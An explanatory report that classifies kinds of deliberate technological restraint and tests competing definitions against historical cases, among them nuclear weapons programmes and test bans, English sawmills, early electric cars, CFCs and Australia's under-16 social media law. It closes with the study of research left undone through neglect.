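# Deliberate Technological Restraint: Concepts and Types

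## Forgoing, delaying, abandoning, relinquishing and restricting a technology

Deliberate technological restraint is a decision not to develop, spread or use a technology that the decider could pursue and has some reason to want. In 1974, for example, biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species, because they worried about public health and the environment. A year later they judged the risks manageable and resumed under strict guidelines (Josh Horton, *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, SRM360, 2025). South Africa went further and dismantled all six of the nuclear weapons it had built.

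The definition has two conditions, ability and desire, and both come in degrees. A government without uranium or engineers is not showing restraint when it builds no nuclear bomb, and neither is someone who turns down a machine they have no use for. In less clear cases, the motives can be hard to determine. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, surveyed the history in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) and found that some projects ended over worries about risk or treaty commitments, while others ended because officials thought them unworkable or too expensive, or because institutions were fighting each other.

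How common restraint looks depends on what one counts. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, judged arms control among states to be the exception, since states mostly compete in military technology with no agreement to limit them. Maas also counts decisions that one government takes alone, and has assembled about 160 candidate cases on that basis, though he says many still need proper analysis. He reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered.

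### The five kinds

These five kinds of restraint differ in ways that matter in practice. Forgoing a technology means seriously considering it and thinking it feasible, but never building it. Delaying means putting off a step that may still be taken later. Abandoning means stopping a programme before it yields a capability in service. Relinquishing means permanently giving up a capability already held. Restricting means allowing the technology but limiting who may have it, how much they may have, or where and for what purpose they may use it.

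Four questions, asked in this order, sort most cases:

1. Does the decision still allow some of the activity? If it does, the decider is restricting.
2. If it allows none, do the deciders foresee a return? If they do, they are delaying.
3. If they foresee no return, did they already hold the capability in working form? If they did, they are relinquishing it.
4. If they held nothing yet, had work begun? If it had, they are abandoning the technology; if not, they are forgoing it.

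How a decision is classified can depend on how "the activity" is defined, so the activity has to be defined first. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a non-governmental body, proposed a moratorium on solar geoengineering that would stop deployment and large outdoor experiments until the science and governance were good enough, but would allow small outdoor experiments. The proposal is a delay if the activity is deployment, but a restriction if it is the whole field, because part of the field would continue.

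The kinds of restraint also differ in what they leave for a later government that wants to reverse course. A delay leaves the people, facilities and plans in place. A state that abandons a programme keeps some of these for a while, and a state that has relinquished a weapon still has citizens who once made one.

### Nuclear weapons: one technology, all five kinds

The 10,000-megaton bomb is an example of a forgone technology. In July 1954 the physicist Edward Teller described a design for one to the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) puts its power at about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built it, and the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

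One example of delaying a technology is the pause in nuclear testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to halt US tests for one year if the other two countries did the same, and talks on making the halt permanent opened on 31 October. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) dates the end of the pause to 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed within weeks.

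Sweden's nuclear weapons programme is an example of abandoning a technology. Sweden worked towards nuclear weapons from 1945, with a goal of 100 tactical bombs. It gave up in 1968, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. According to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010), the country could by then have produced weapons within a few years.

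South Africa relinquished nuclear weapons after it had built six, each with an estimated yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, and part of a seventh. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990. The uranium from the last of them went back to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991.

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union restricted nuclear testing in a treaty signed on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border.

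Maas lists the 10-gigaton bomb among the technologies that states deliberately left unbuilt, but it is doubtful that many people apart from Teller ever wanted it. Norris Bradbury, who directed the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, told the same committee that the country could already make deliverable 3-megaton warheads routinely and that any new types should be small. One member was shocked and said that such a bomb "would contaminate the earth". The chairman, I. I. Rabi, considered the proposal an "advertising stunt". A scientist who had worked with Teller told Wellerstein that Teller was serious about it, but only "until the next enthusiasm took over."

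Rabi was at least partly wrong. Wellerstein (2021) explains in *An unearthly spectacle* that Teller had described two devices, the 10,000-megaton bomb Sundial and its 1,000-megaton trigger, Gnomon. Livermore, Teller's laboratory, kept working on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place. The United States therefore seems to have forgone Sundial and abandoned Gnomon, though this conclusion is provisional because most of Teller's testimony is still classified.

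The 1958 pause covered only nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hurried through last-minute tests that September and October, and the American and Soviet stockpiles kept growing during the pause. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. After the pause broke down, Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, count a record 178 tests by the four nuclear powers in 1962. The pause probably only delayed some of the tests.

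Sweden deliberately blurred the line between civilian and military nuclear work. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, describes how the defence research agency and a state-controlled nuclear company designed the civilian reactors so that they could also produce plutonium for weapons. From 1958 parliament funded "protection research", officially the study of how to defend the country against nuclear attack, which the agency used as cover for work on weapons design. When Sweden stopped, it still lacked a plant to extract the plutonium, a supply of heavy water for the reactors and an aircraft fully adapted to carry the bomb. Because of these gaps, the case counts as abandoning. But Sweden kept its civilian reactors, so a historian of nuclear technology as a whole, rather than of nuclear weapons, could equally classify the decision as restricting.

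South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons "for good" in the sense that it made a commitment backed by law and inspection, which does not mean that it could never build them again. Barletta and Ellington (1999) set out the sequence in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. De Klerk chose to dismantle one complete weapon at a time, which kept a deterrent until the last one was gone, although destroying half of every device first would have disarmed the country sooner. He told parliament about the programme only on 24 March 1993, when he said that the hardware and design information no longer existed and, as The Independent reported, that the country would never build such devices again. Workers filled the test shafts with concrete that July while international inspectors watched, and a law of the same year made it a crime for South Africans to take part in developing nuclear weapons. However,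 about 1,000 people had worked on the programme over its life, and the country still holds highly enriched uranium for civilian purposes under international safeguards.

The government had already restrained the same programme in other ways. In September 1985 de Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, restricted its size by confirming a limit of seven bombs, and the government abandoned its work on plutonium devices.

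The 1963 treaty sharply cut radioactive fallout, which was its signatories' main aim, but did little to slow the development of weapons. President Kennedy had won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests, and such tests continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese add that public pressure for a complete ban weakened once the explosions were no longer visible, which the negotiators had not expected.

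### Six dimensions of any restraint

Restraints of the same kind can differ along six dimensions: who decides, who is bound, scope, stage, duration and means. The first two are separate because the people who decide on a restraint are not always the people bound by it. Horton points out that anyone who prohibits something has to specify which activities and actors the prohibition covers and, if it is temporary, the conditions for lifting it. Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control by the stage of a weapon's life at which it applies. They also distinguish its means, which range from binding treaties and customary law to non-binding instruments and even tacit understandings between states.

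Stage needs a list of its own. A technology can pass through seven:

- Research: finding out whether something could work, and how.
- Development: turning that knowledge into a design that somebody could build.
- Testing: trying the design out, from bench models up to a full nuclear explosion.
- Production: making the thing, singly or in quantity.
- Possession: holding it, including in storage.
- Deployment: putting it in place, ready for use.
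- Use: operating it for its purpose, which for a weapon means firing it.

Programmes do not always go through these stages in order, and they can skip some. According to de Klerk, South Africa went from developing nuclear weapons to possessing them without a test explosion. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash near the southern tip of Africa. Some US agencies thought it was a nuclear test, but South Africa denied involvement. If de Klerk's account is true, a ban on testing alone would not have kept South Africa from the bomb. Outside the military field, deploying a technology often means using it, as with solar geoengineering.

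Treaties differ greatly in how many stages they cover. The 1996 Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a zone free of nuclear weapons, prohibits nearly everything from research to the stationing of other countries' weapons. The 1963 treaty covers one stage. Its full text is in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, and on the six dimensions it comes out like this:

| Dimension | Question | The 1963 test ban |
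|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Who takes the decision? | The governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union |
| Who is bound | Whose conduct does it limit? | Those three and every state that joined; France and China stayed out |
| Scope | Which activities does it cover? | Any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and any underground one that spreads debris beyond the country's borders |
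| Stage | At what point in the technology's life does it apply? | Testing |
| Duration | How long does it last, and what ends it? | Unlimited, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |
| Means | By what instrument does it work? | A binding treaty without inspections; each side watches the others with its own instruments |

Two of these entries, the scope and the means, could easily have been different. The scope includes "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests, so a country could not escape the treaty by calling a blast an engineering project. The means depended on the scope. Talks on a complete ban had stalled for years over inspections. The Americans wanted them in order to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev regarded them as spying. Once the negotiators left out underground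 tests, they no longer needed inspectors, and they finished the text in ten days.

### The same words in other hands

Authors use these terms differently. The best-known example is the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which called for "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". Joy had mainly future technologies in mind, and people cannot give up a technology they do not yet have, so his relinquishment is mostly forgoing. Scharre and Lamberth use the word in the narrower sense, for states that give up a weapon they possess. The Nuclear Threat Initiative writes of South Africa's "abandonment" of its programme, although the country had already finished the weapons.

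The meaning of "restraint" varies. Maas uses it to mean indefinitely holding back from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. He treats delay as a separate but related category, and has another for giving up technologies after they have been developed, which roughly matches relinquishing.

The terms "ban" and "moratorium" cause the most confusion. A ban is a prohibition meant to last, with no stated condition for lifting it. A moratorium, or "pause" in everyday language, is temporary or provisional. Horton makes the same distinction and shows how often people blur it. Some moratoria have conditions too demanding or too vague for anyone to meet, and he cites gene therapy that alters inherited DNA as a case where a moratorium effectively became a ban. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited countries to consider prohibiting most geoengineering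 that might affect biodiversity. The decision was not binding and no country has acted on it, yet some groups describe it as a moratorium already in force.

Horton's classification is slightly inconsistent. He classes a proposed international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering as a ban, largely because its proponents name no way of lifting it. But he classes as a moratorium the global non-deployment agreement that the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended in 2024, which has no lifting conditions either. Historians also mix the terms, as when Wellerstein calls the pause of 1958 a "Test Ban Moratorium". It is therefore safest to classify a prohibition by its termination condition, meaning the date, event or decision rule that would end it, rather than by its label.

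### Restraints that change kind

One kind of restraint can turn into another without anyone announcing the change, as happened with nuclear weapons in Sweden. In 1956 Prime Minister Tage Erlander, whose party was split, persuaded its leaders to put off the question for two years. In 1958 parliament held that a decision would still be premature, and in 1959 a party committee concluded that it could wait until at least the mid-1960s. Public support for the bomb fell from 40 per cent in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965. The military lost enthusiasm too, partly because the navy and even the air force feared for their other projects. By the time Sweden signed away the option in 1968, after twelve years of delay, it had already largely abandoned the bomb.

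An abandoned project can also help start a new one. In 1956 Soviet engineers built a bomb called RDS-202, with a planned yield of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons. Officials postponed the test because they could not predict the blast and the fallout, then put the bomb into long-term storage, and in 1958 decided to dismantle it. Only the huge casing survived. When weapons scientists found it a few years later, its size apparently encouraged them to pursue a full-scale test of a new and much larger design, the Tsar Bomba.

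The longest-running example is American nuclear testing. On 3 August 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 to halt tests for nine months, as the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported. The government was then to be allowed up to 15 more tests for safety and reliability over a little more than three years, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*, and all testing was to end after September 1996. The government conducted none of those 15 tests. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the halt to September 1994 on condition that no other nation tested. China tested that October, but the Congressional Research Service's chronology (2003) shows that the United States still extended the halt by another year.

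The law also provided that the prohibition on American tests would lapse if a foreign state tested after 30 September 1996. Several states have done so, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* notes. A treaty against all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, would have replaced the law with a firmer commitment, but it has never entered into force, even though Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 ratifications. The nine-month delay has lasted 34 years, and the condition for ending it has been met for most of that time. The United States has given up explosive testing in practice, but its legal position is much closer to a postponement of the next test.

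That difference began to matter in the autumn of 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other states. It was not clear that he meant explosions. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, that some people thought he meant missile tests, and that later statements by his officials did not settle the matter. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Testing had not resumed by 31 August 2026, when the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the General Assembly that a resumption "would erode decades of restraint" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

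## Four views of what counts as deliberate restraint

Almost any list of countries that held back from a technology would include Sweden and South Africa. Other cases are harder to agree on, partly because people compile these lists for different purposes. Some want to know whether anyone can stop a powerful technology, while others ask whether moral concern can outweigh profit. Others study how societies get rid of a technology already in use, or what governments are doing when they announce a ban.

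### The definitions

Maas reserves the word "restraint" for holding a technology back indefinitely, but he describes his catalogue of cases as also covering delays and abandonment after development, whether the decision comes from one actor, from several acting together or from outsiders who impose it. His Verfassungsblog essay includes cases in which nobody made such a decision, such as the flying shuttle, a simple weaving aid that appeared in 1733, after people had woven cloth for five thousand years. The same list includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan and a Soviet missile force delayed by bureaucratic infighting. Maas includes such varied cases because he is looking for ways that might hold back dangerous AI, and a government might be able to make deliberate use of something that once delayed a technology by accident.

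The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023) from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a much narrower definition. An actor resists a technological temptation when it could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. The concerns need not be the actor's own. The project also examines when "risks the decisionmaker does not believe in" outweigh incentives.

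The group has investigated three cases and estimated what each one cost, in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023):

- Geoengineering: $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power, in the countries that turned away from it: $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers: $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1,000,000 lives in the Covid-19 pandemic alone.

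The definition depends on such numbers, because an actor that gave up nothing of value was never tempted. But the numbers are easy to dispute. For example, someone who expects geoengineering to fail would put its value near zero and remove it from the list.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains why the group counts restraint only when the technology is valuable. The world builds almost none of the machines it could, but most would be worthless, and nobody deserves credit for not building one that spreads caviar on roads. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) therefore lists seemingly valuable technologies that people slowed down over safety or ethics. For instance, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

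*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, whose author investigated several of these cases, describes resisted temptations as technologies where existing institutions have achieved a long-term pause. Unlike the strict wording, this description doesn't require concern for others, so it would include a technology that a country paused purely for its own safety.

Scholars of phase-out start from technologies in everyday use. *From terminating to transforming* (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) defines phase-outs as governance interventions that aim to terminate specific technologies, substances, processes or practices that people consider harmful. Governments can use bans, taxes, performance standards or the removal of subsidies, and some carmakers have made voluntary efforts to phase out the combustion engine.

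In *Technologies in Decline* (2023), Koretsky and Stegmaier treat phase-out as part of a larger field. Koretsky's term "decline" means a measurable fall in the production or use of something, whatever the cause. Stegmaier prefers "discontinuation", which is harder to measure. It occurs when the relations that make up a technology become so misaligned, deliberately or by chance, that the technology loses its distinctive character. With their co-editors, they sort cases by how much is declining, from a single product to a whole system, and by the extent to which anyone is pursuing the decline. Only the pursued cases are candidates for deliberate restraint, and even these seldom end production or use entirely. DDT, for example, is still used against insects that carry disease, so in practice a phase-out can result in a restriction.

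The newest of the four views focuses on how people argue about bans rather than on what happens to the technology. In *An anatomy of digital technology bans*, Iglesias Keller and Appelman (2026) observe that so-called bans on digital technologies rarely prohibit them completely. They add that calls for such bans have gained ground in liberal democracies, while similar measures elsewhere are seen as hallmarks of authoritarian rule. They treat "technology bans" mainly as regulatory discourse, meaning the narratives, justifications and disputes that shape regulation, and identify three types: geopolitical measures, protection of vulnerable populations, and bans in the public interest. Because these are types of argument, a single measure can fall under more than one. Tech Policy Press' *The TikTok Ban Paradox* lists national security, the protection of user data and the shielding of vulnerable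 users among the promises governments make about platform restrictions.

### Four cases under each definition

Four cases show how the views differ: sawmills that English investors left unbuilt, electric cars in the 1900s, the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, and Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. Maas's survey includes the first two. AI Impacts lists CFCs as a plausible case that it has not investigated, and Koretsky and Stegmaier's volume cites the CFC ban as a success. For the remaining verdicts, this report applies each definition to a case that the definition's proponents have not classified.

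| Case | Indefinite withholding | Resisted temptation | Phase-out and decline | Ban as discourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English sawmills | In the catalogue as a delay; doubtful under the definition | No: investors feared a penalty, a riot or a loss of their own | No: England had almost no sawmills to phase out | Outside the framework, which covers digital technology |
| Electric cars | In the catalogue as a delay; fails the definition | No: buyers were not trying to spare anyone else | Decline, but no phase-out | Outside the framework |
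| CFCs | In a separate category, for technologies given up after development | Plausible | Yes | Outside the framework; the nearest type is a public-interest ban |
| Under-16 social media ban | Doubtful: the platforms stay in service for everyone else | Depends on who the actor is | No: the law does not aim to end social media | Yes: protection of a vulnerable population |

The disagreement over CFCs is mostly about whether restraint can begin after a technology is in use. Refrigerators already contained CFCs when governments agreed to ban the chemicals, so CFCs are a natural case for scholars of phase-out but a marginal one for Maas, whose definition concerns technologies that people hold back from the start. AI Impacts allows restraint at any stage, but its two pages word the condition on harm slightly differently. One requires harms that would not directly affect the actor, and the other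 requires only harms "not imminently accruing to the decision-maker". Ozone loss affects everyone, including the decision-makers, so CFCs fit the second wording better.

Australia's law, in force since December 2025, requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Despite its name, it is a restriction. Whether anyone resisted a temptation depends on who counts as the actor. The platforms did not choose to lose young users, and it is hard to say what value the government, which did make the choice, expected to gain from teenagers' accounts. AI Impacts treats whole countries as the actors in its nuclear power case. If Australia is treated the same way, the question is how much the country gave up, which nobody can answer without first deciding whether social media is good for children.

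The Australian case is the easiest of the four for Iglesias Keller and Appelman, because the argument for the law is about protecting children. Calling a group vulnerable can also work against it. *We are giving Big Tech what they want*, a critique of under-16 bans, argues that such laws recast children from innocent victims into victims of their own behaviour, which then justifies taking power away from them. It also says the bans seem to have appeared first in places with an unusually low age of criminal responsibility, which is 10 in much of Australia. With so few countries to compare, that pattern could easily be a coincidence.

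### Why England had so few sawmills

According to Maas, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because of a widespread and mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. Cooney (1991), in *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills*, found this belief in the *Builder's Dictionary* of 1734, which said Parliament had prohibited the mills because they would spoil the sawyers' trade and ruin many families. Other reference books copied the claim, one as late as 1819-20. A search of the journals of both Houses and an index of statutes found no such Act, though a fire in 1834 destroyed some of Parliament's records. The only real prohibition Cooney reports is a 1635 order by Charles I against a single wind-powered mill. He speculates that a friend of the sawyers may have planted the statement in the dictionary. If so, the false report was meant to deter sawmills as a real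 ban would, which makes the case relevant to the study of bans as discourse.

People held the belief, but it may not be why they built nothing. In 1768 Robert Dossie, a member of the Society of Arts, which promoted sawmills, discussed three obstacles to them: the sawyers' opposition, the supposed law and the cost. Bowett (2008), in *London's First Commercial Sawmill*, thinks cost mattered most, and gives figures. In 1751 the import duty on a cubic foot of oak was about 2 pence as a log and 5 pence as sawn board. A standard board, twelve feet long, a foot wide and an inch thick, contains one cubic foot. Importing the wood as a log therefore saved about 3 pence in duty per board, but hand sawyers charged at least 18 pence to cut the board.

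These figures explain why merchants bought boards that Dutch mills had already sawn. They do not show that an English mill would have lost money, since a mill was meant to reduce those 18 pence. Nobody has found the mills' own costs and profits, as Cooney acknowledges in a second article with the main title *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills* (1998).

The years after the supposed law and the threat of riots had lost some of their force provide a better test. By the late 1750s the Society of Arts had concluded that no law prohibited sawmills, and it offered prizes for a working one. The timber merchant Charles Dingley, with the Society's encouragement, built one at Limehouse in London in 1767 for £4,454. A mob led by sawyers wrecked it in May 1768. Parliament awarded Dingley £2,000 and in 1769 made it a felony to damage sawmills. If fear of the law or of the sawyers had been holding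 investors back, mills should have spread quickly after that.

Historians disagree about how soon sawmills spread in England. The Society declared in the early 1780s that they were "now firmly established in England". Bowett finds indirect support in the customs returns, which show that imports of unsawn timber rose greatly from the 1760s, and he thinks the events of 1768 and 1769 opened the way for other entrepreneurs. Cooney sees little sign of substantial progress before the 1820s, when steam-powered mills began to multiply. The Limehouse mill was a poor example for other entrepreneurs, because by 1795 it had stood idle for many years.

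Cooney argues that English investors had little to gain from building sawmills. Britain was short of timber, and the Dutch were formidable competitors, with 450 sawmills in 1731 and cheap transport by sea and river. One Dutch mill cut as much in four or five days as hand sawyers did in sixty. People did build sawmills where conditions were better, as on the River Spey in Scotland, where forests stood close to the water. A London company had at least 20 water-powered mills there by 1735, around the time the *Builder's Dictionary* described sawmills as illegal in England. Cooney allows that if the likely profit was modest, the sawyers' hostility could have been enough to deter investors.

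The belief probably played a small part, and Maas gives it too much weight. Evidence that dozens of mills opened in the 1770s would change this assessment.

### Electric cars and weak batteries

Maas's other example is the electric car. He writes that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s but soon declined, because people came to see petrol cars as more masculine and aspired to go touring. A reader of the essay found this deeply implausible and thought weak batteries were a much more likely cause, pointing out that the energy a battery can store per kilogram has risen several-fold since 1990 alone. Another reader answered that the engineering and the culture were hard to separate, since electric cars had a feminine image partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand crank to start them.

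Battery improvements since 1990 are only indirect evidence, since buyers in 1905 were comparing electric cars with the petrol cars of 1905. But Maas's own account partly supports the point about batteries, because people who want to go touring want range.

The essay answers objections of this sort in general terms. Maas argues that it is hard to find out why people turned a technology down, and that later observers tend to assume an unbuilt technology could never have worked and that its would-be builders knew this. Unbuilt technologies also leave few or no records, so historians probably undercount restraint. Both points are reasonable, but they offer little support for this case. Manufacturers built electric cars and sold them in numbers, so there should be plenty of records. Even if missing records hide some true cases of restraint, that is no reason to accept a doubtful one.

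Even if Maas is right about masculinity, the case does not meet his definition, because many buyers were each choosing a car, not deciding whether America should have electric cars.

### The conditions in dispute

Most of these disagreements come down to four conditions: intention, believed feasibility, temptation and concern for others.

Maas's definition of restraint requires intention, though his catalogue does not. Intention also distinguishes a phase-out from a decline. If restraint did not have to be intentional, it would include every invention that nobody thought of and the research that nobody funds, which some scholars call undone science. Those absences may matter as much as deliberate ones, but they need other explanations.

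Feasibility has to be judged by what the decision-makers believed at the time. A government that cancels a weapon it expects to work has shown restraint, even if the weapon would have failed. Cancelling a weapon because engineers say it will not work is not restraint, even if the engineers are wrong. English investors could see sawmills working in Holland, so the English sawmill case meets this condition.

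The sawmill case is weakest on temptation. Requiring temptation also has an odd consequence for AI, as Grace points out. If an AI system would probably destroy the world, including its makers, then it is as useless to them as the caviar spreader, so someone who believes this and declines to build it has not resisted any temptation. A developer who thinks the same system would probably be safe and hugely profitable, but stops because of the danger to others, has resisted a great deal. If two laboratories stopped the same project for these different reasons, only the second would belong on AI Impacts' list.

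Concern for others is the most demanding condition, and only AI Impacts requires it. Rinscheid and colleagues come close, since their phase-outs target things that people consider harmful, but the people harmed may be the ones who decide. The condition can exclude cases such as Sweden's decision not to build a nuclear bomb, because the armed forces lost enthusiasm partly out of concern for their own other projects.

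Motives are also the easiest thing to misjudge. Maas lists Excalibur, an American project for missile defence in space, among the weapons the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts puts Excalibur on a separate list of actors who failed to pursue their own interests for some other reason, and says it has not investigated the case.

Deliberate restraint in the general sense requires that people intend to hold back, believe the technology is feasible and are tempted by it, whatever their motive. Electric cars don't count, because nobody decided to hold them back. The sawmills count only if investors expected them to be profitable. CFCs count as a technology that was given up, and social media under the Australian law counts as one that was restricted. A study of whether ethical concerns can outweigh profit also needs AI Impacts' condition, which leaves far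 fewer cases.

### What the archives would have to show

The best evidence of deliberate restraint is a document written by or for the decision-maker before the decision that describes the technology as workable, sets out its expected effects and gives a reason for rejecting it. Explanations written afterwards are weaker evidence because by then people have a reputation to protect.

For the sawmills, that would mean a timber merchant's letters or a lawyer's opinion from before the late 1750s, in which someone calculates that a mill would be profitable but drops the plan because of the supposed Act. A merchant's estimate that the mill would lose money would count against Maas. The records of the Society of Arts are of limited help because, Cooney reports, they do not show how the Society concluded that the ban was a myth.

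Regional Furniture Society's *A case of proto-Luddism* (2022) reprints the trial that followed the wrecking of the Limehouse mill, from the published proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A trial of rioters can show what the sawyers did and perhaps why, but it provides little evidence about the merchants who never built a mill.

For electric cars, the useful records are sales, prices and ranges by model, broken down by type of buyer. Firms that ran delivery vans on short city routes had little use for touring and presumably cared less about looking masculine. If these firms kept their electric vans long after private drivers had switched, taste or touring would be a plausible cause of the wider decline. If they switched at the same time, batteries or running costs would be more likely causes.

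Iglesias Keller and Appelman's approach requires much less research, because they study the public justification itself. For Australia, the parliamentary debates would be enough. Cabinet papers would be needed only to find out whether ministers believed what they said.

Bowett quotes the claim about Parliament and the sawmills from the 1726 edition of Richard Neve's builder's dictionary, but Cooney writes that this edition has nothing on the subject and that the claim may have first appeared in print in 1734. Checking the 1726 edition would show whether the rumour was at least eight years older than Cooney thought.

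## The view that many technologies are missing through neglect

Most research that never happens leaves no record, because nobody proposed it or turned it down. A plan that someone gave up, such as a merchant's plan for a sawmill, might at least be mentioned in a letter. Some sociologists of science study research that was never done. They argue that funding, careers, markets and industry interests shape what people research and build, and that much gets left out without anyone refusing it.

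Their main concept is undone science. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, use the term for research that is left unfunded, incomplete or ignored although social movements or other civil society groups often think it worth doing. They argue that this happens mainly because research is expensive and elites set the agendas of public and private funders, so science tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. This is only a tendency, because elites disagree among themselves and scientists can do some work without grants.

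Hess, one of the paper's six authors, later wrote a book on the idea, *Undone Science* (2016), which concentrates on movements of activists, advocates and entrepreneurs who want to change whole industries. *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* quotes a narrower definition of undone science, which covers research that such groups look for when they try to document a technology's risks, but find missing or badly underfunded. That definition mostly concerns the hazards of existing technologies, while the wider 2010 definition also covers technologies that nobody developed.

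### Chlorine and refinery air

Substitutes for chlorine are an example of missing technology. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the US and Canadian governments, argued that regulators should presume that all chlorinated industrial chemicals are dangerous and that industry should give up most major uses of chlorine. Other advocates of the plan pointed out that it required a systematic search for alternatives, which nobody had done.

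Jeff Howard, who conducted 27 interviews about the dispute, concluded that the search was technically feasible. But companies had spent a century developing chlorine chemistry and its markets, and the few scientists who worked on anything else had little funding. Regulators restricted one substance at a time, after detailed proof of harm, and left the search for alternatives to any agency that chose to take it up. One person at the Commission, who opposed its proposal, saw no reason why the world could not live without chlorine, but called people "captives of our past". Industry resisted bitterly, both governments refused to act, and the campaigners dropped the plan in the mid-1990s.

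Howard distinguishes the missing substitutes from "undoable" science. Regulators could never have tested all of the tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of chlorinated substances, by-products and breakdown products. Leaving that work undone cannot be restraint, since nobody had the means to do it.

Air pollution beside refineries and chemical plants is a case of missing knowledge. Residents who suspected that emissions made them ill wanted to know what they breathed during the worst minutes, when a plant burned off gas or had an accident. Official samples usually ran for 24 hours every sixth day. Activists therefore used "buckets", cheap samplers that an engineering firm designed in 1994 to collect air over a few minutes. In 2001 one group reported benzene at 29 times the legal limit near a refinery in New Sarpy, Louisiana. State officials rejected such comparisons because the legal limits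 applied to averages over eight hours or a year.

Gwen Ottinger, who volunteered with two of the groups, found that the official standards both helped and hindered them. Activists had their samples analysed by the government's method, which gave the results some credibility. In Norco, also in Louisiana, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme after residents found high concentrations of toxic compounds. But Shell's programme was designed around long-term averages too, so the effects of short peaks remained unstudied. Ottinger's account does not suggest that anyone chose averages to hide the peaks.

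### Proctor's three sources of ignorance

The historian of science Robert Proctor classifies ignorance by where it comes from. His chapter in Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), a collection on how ignorance arises and persists, describes three sources:

- Not yet known: questions that science has not answered so far, such as how life began.
- Passed over by selection: things people leave unstudied because they are looking at something else.
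- Kept up on purpose: ignorance or doubt that somebody produces or maintains as a strategy.

Proctor's example of selection is a technology that Europe failed to import, the plants that women in the West Indies used to end pregnancies. Colonial traders brought home the potato and quinine but not these plants, although the naturalist Maria Sibylla Merian had described one of them, the peacock flower. European governments wanted larger populations and had no use for such plants. Proctor thinks it quite possible that nobody ever decided to ignore this knowledge.

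Tobacco is his example of strategy. In 1954 cigarette makers set up a research council that eventually spent hundreds of millions of dollars, very little of it to study whether smoking is harmful. One company stated the aim in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product."

Proctor's categories overlap. He writes that federal funding for solar energy research fell to zero when Ronald Reagan became president, and treats this as ignorance that arose passively, but he also attributes the cut to a decision to favour fossil fuels. The loss of knowledge may have been a side effect, but someone chose to stop funding the research.

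### Research on diseases of the poor

Spending on diseases of the poor is a measured example of selection. Companies have little to gain from treatments for people who cannot pay, and *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* lists lack of profit and excessive cost among the reasons why research does not happen. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts worldwide spending on research and development for neglected diseases at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. By comparison, the US National Institutes of Health alone received $47.2 billion for 2026, according to the *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, which represents social science associations.

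Total spending on neglected diseases reached a record in 2018. But DNDi, a non-profit developer of medicines, pointed out that funding for the group known as neglected tropical diseases was $34 million (9.1 per cent) lower that year than in 2009.

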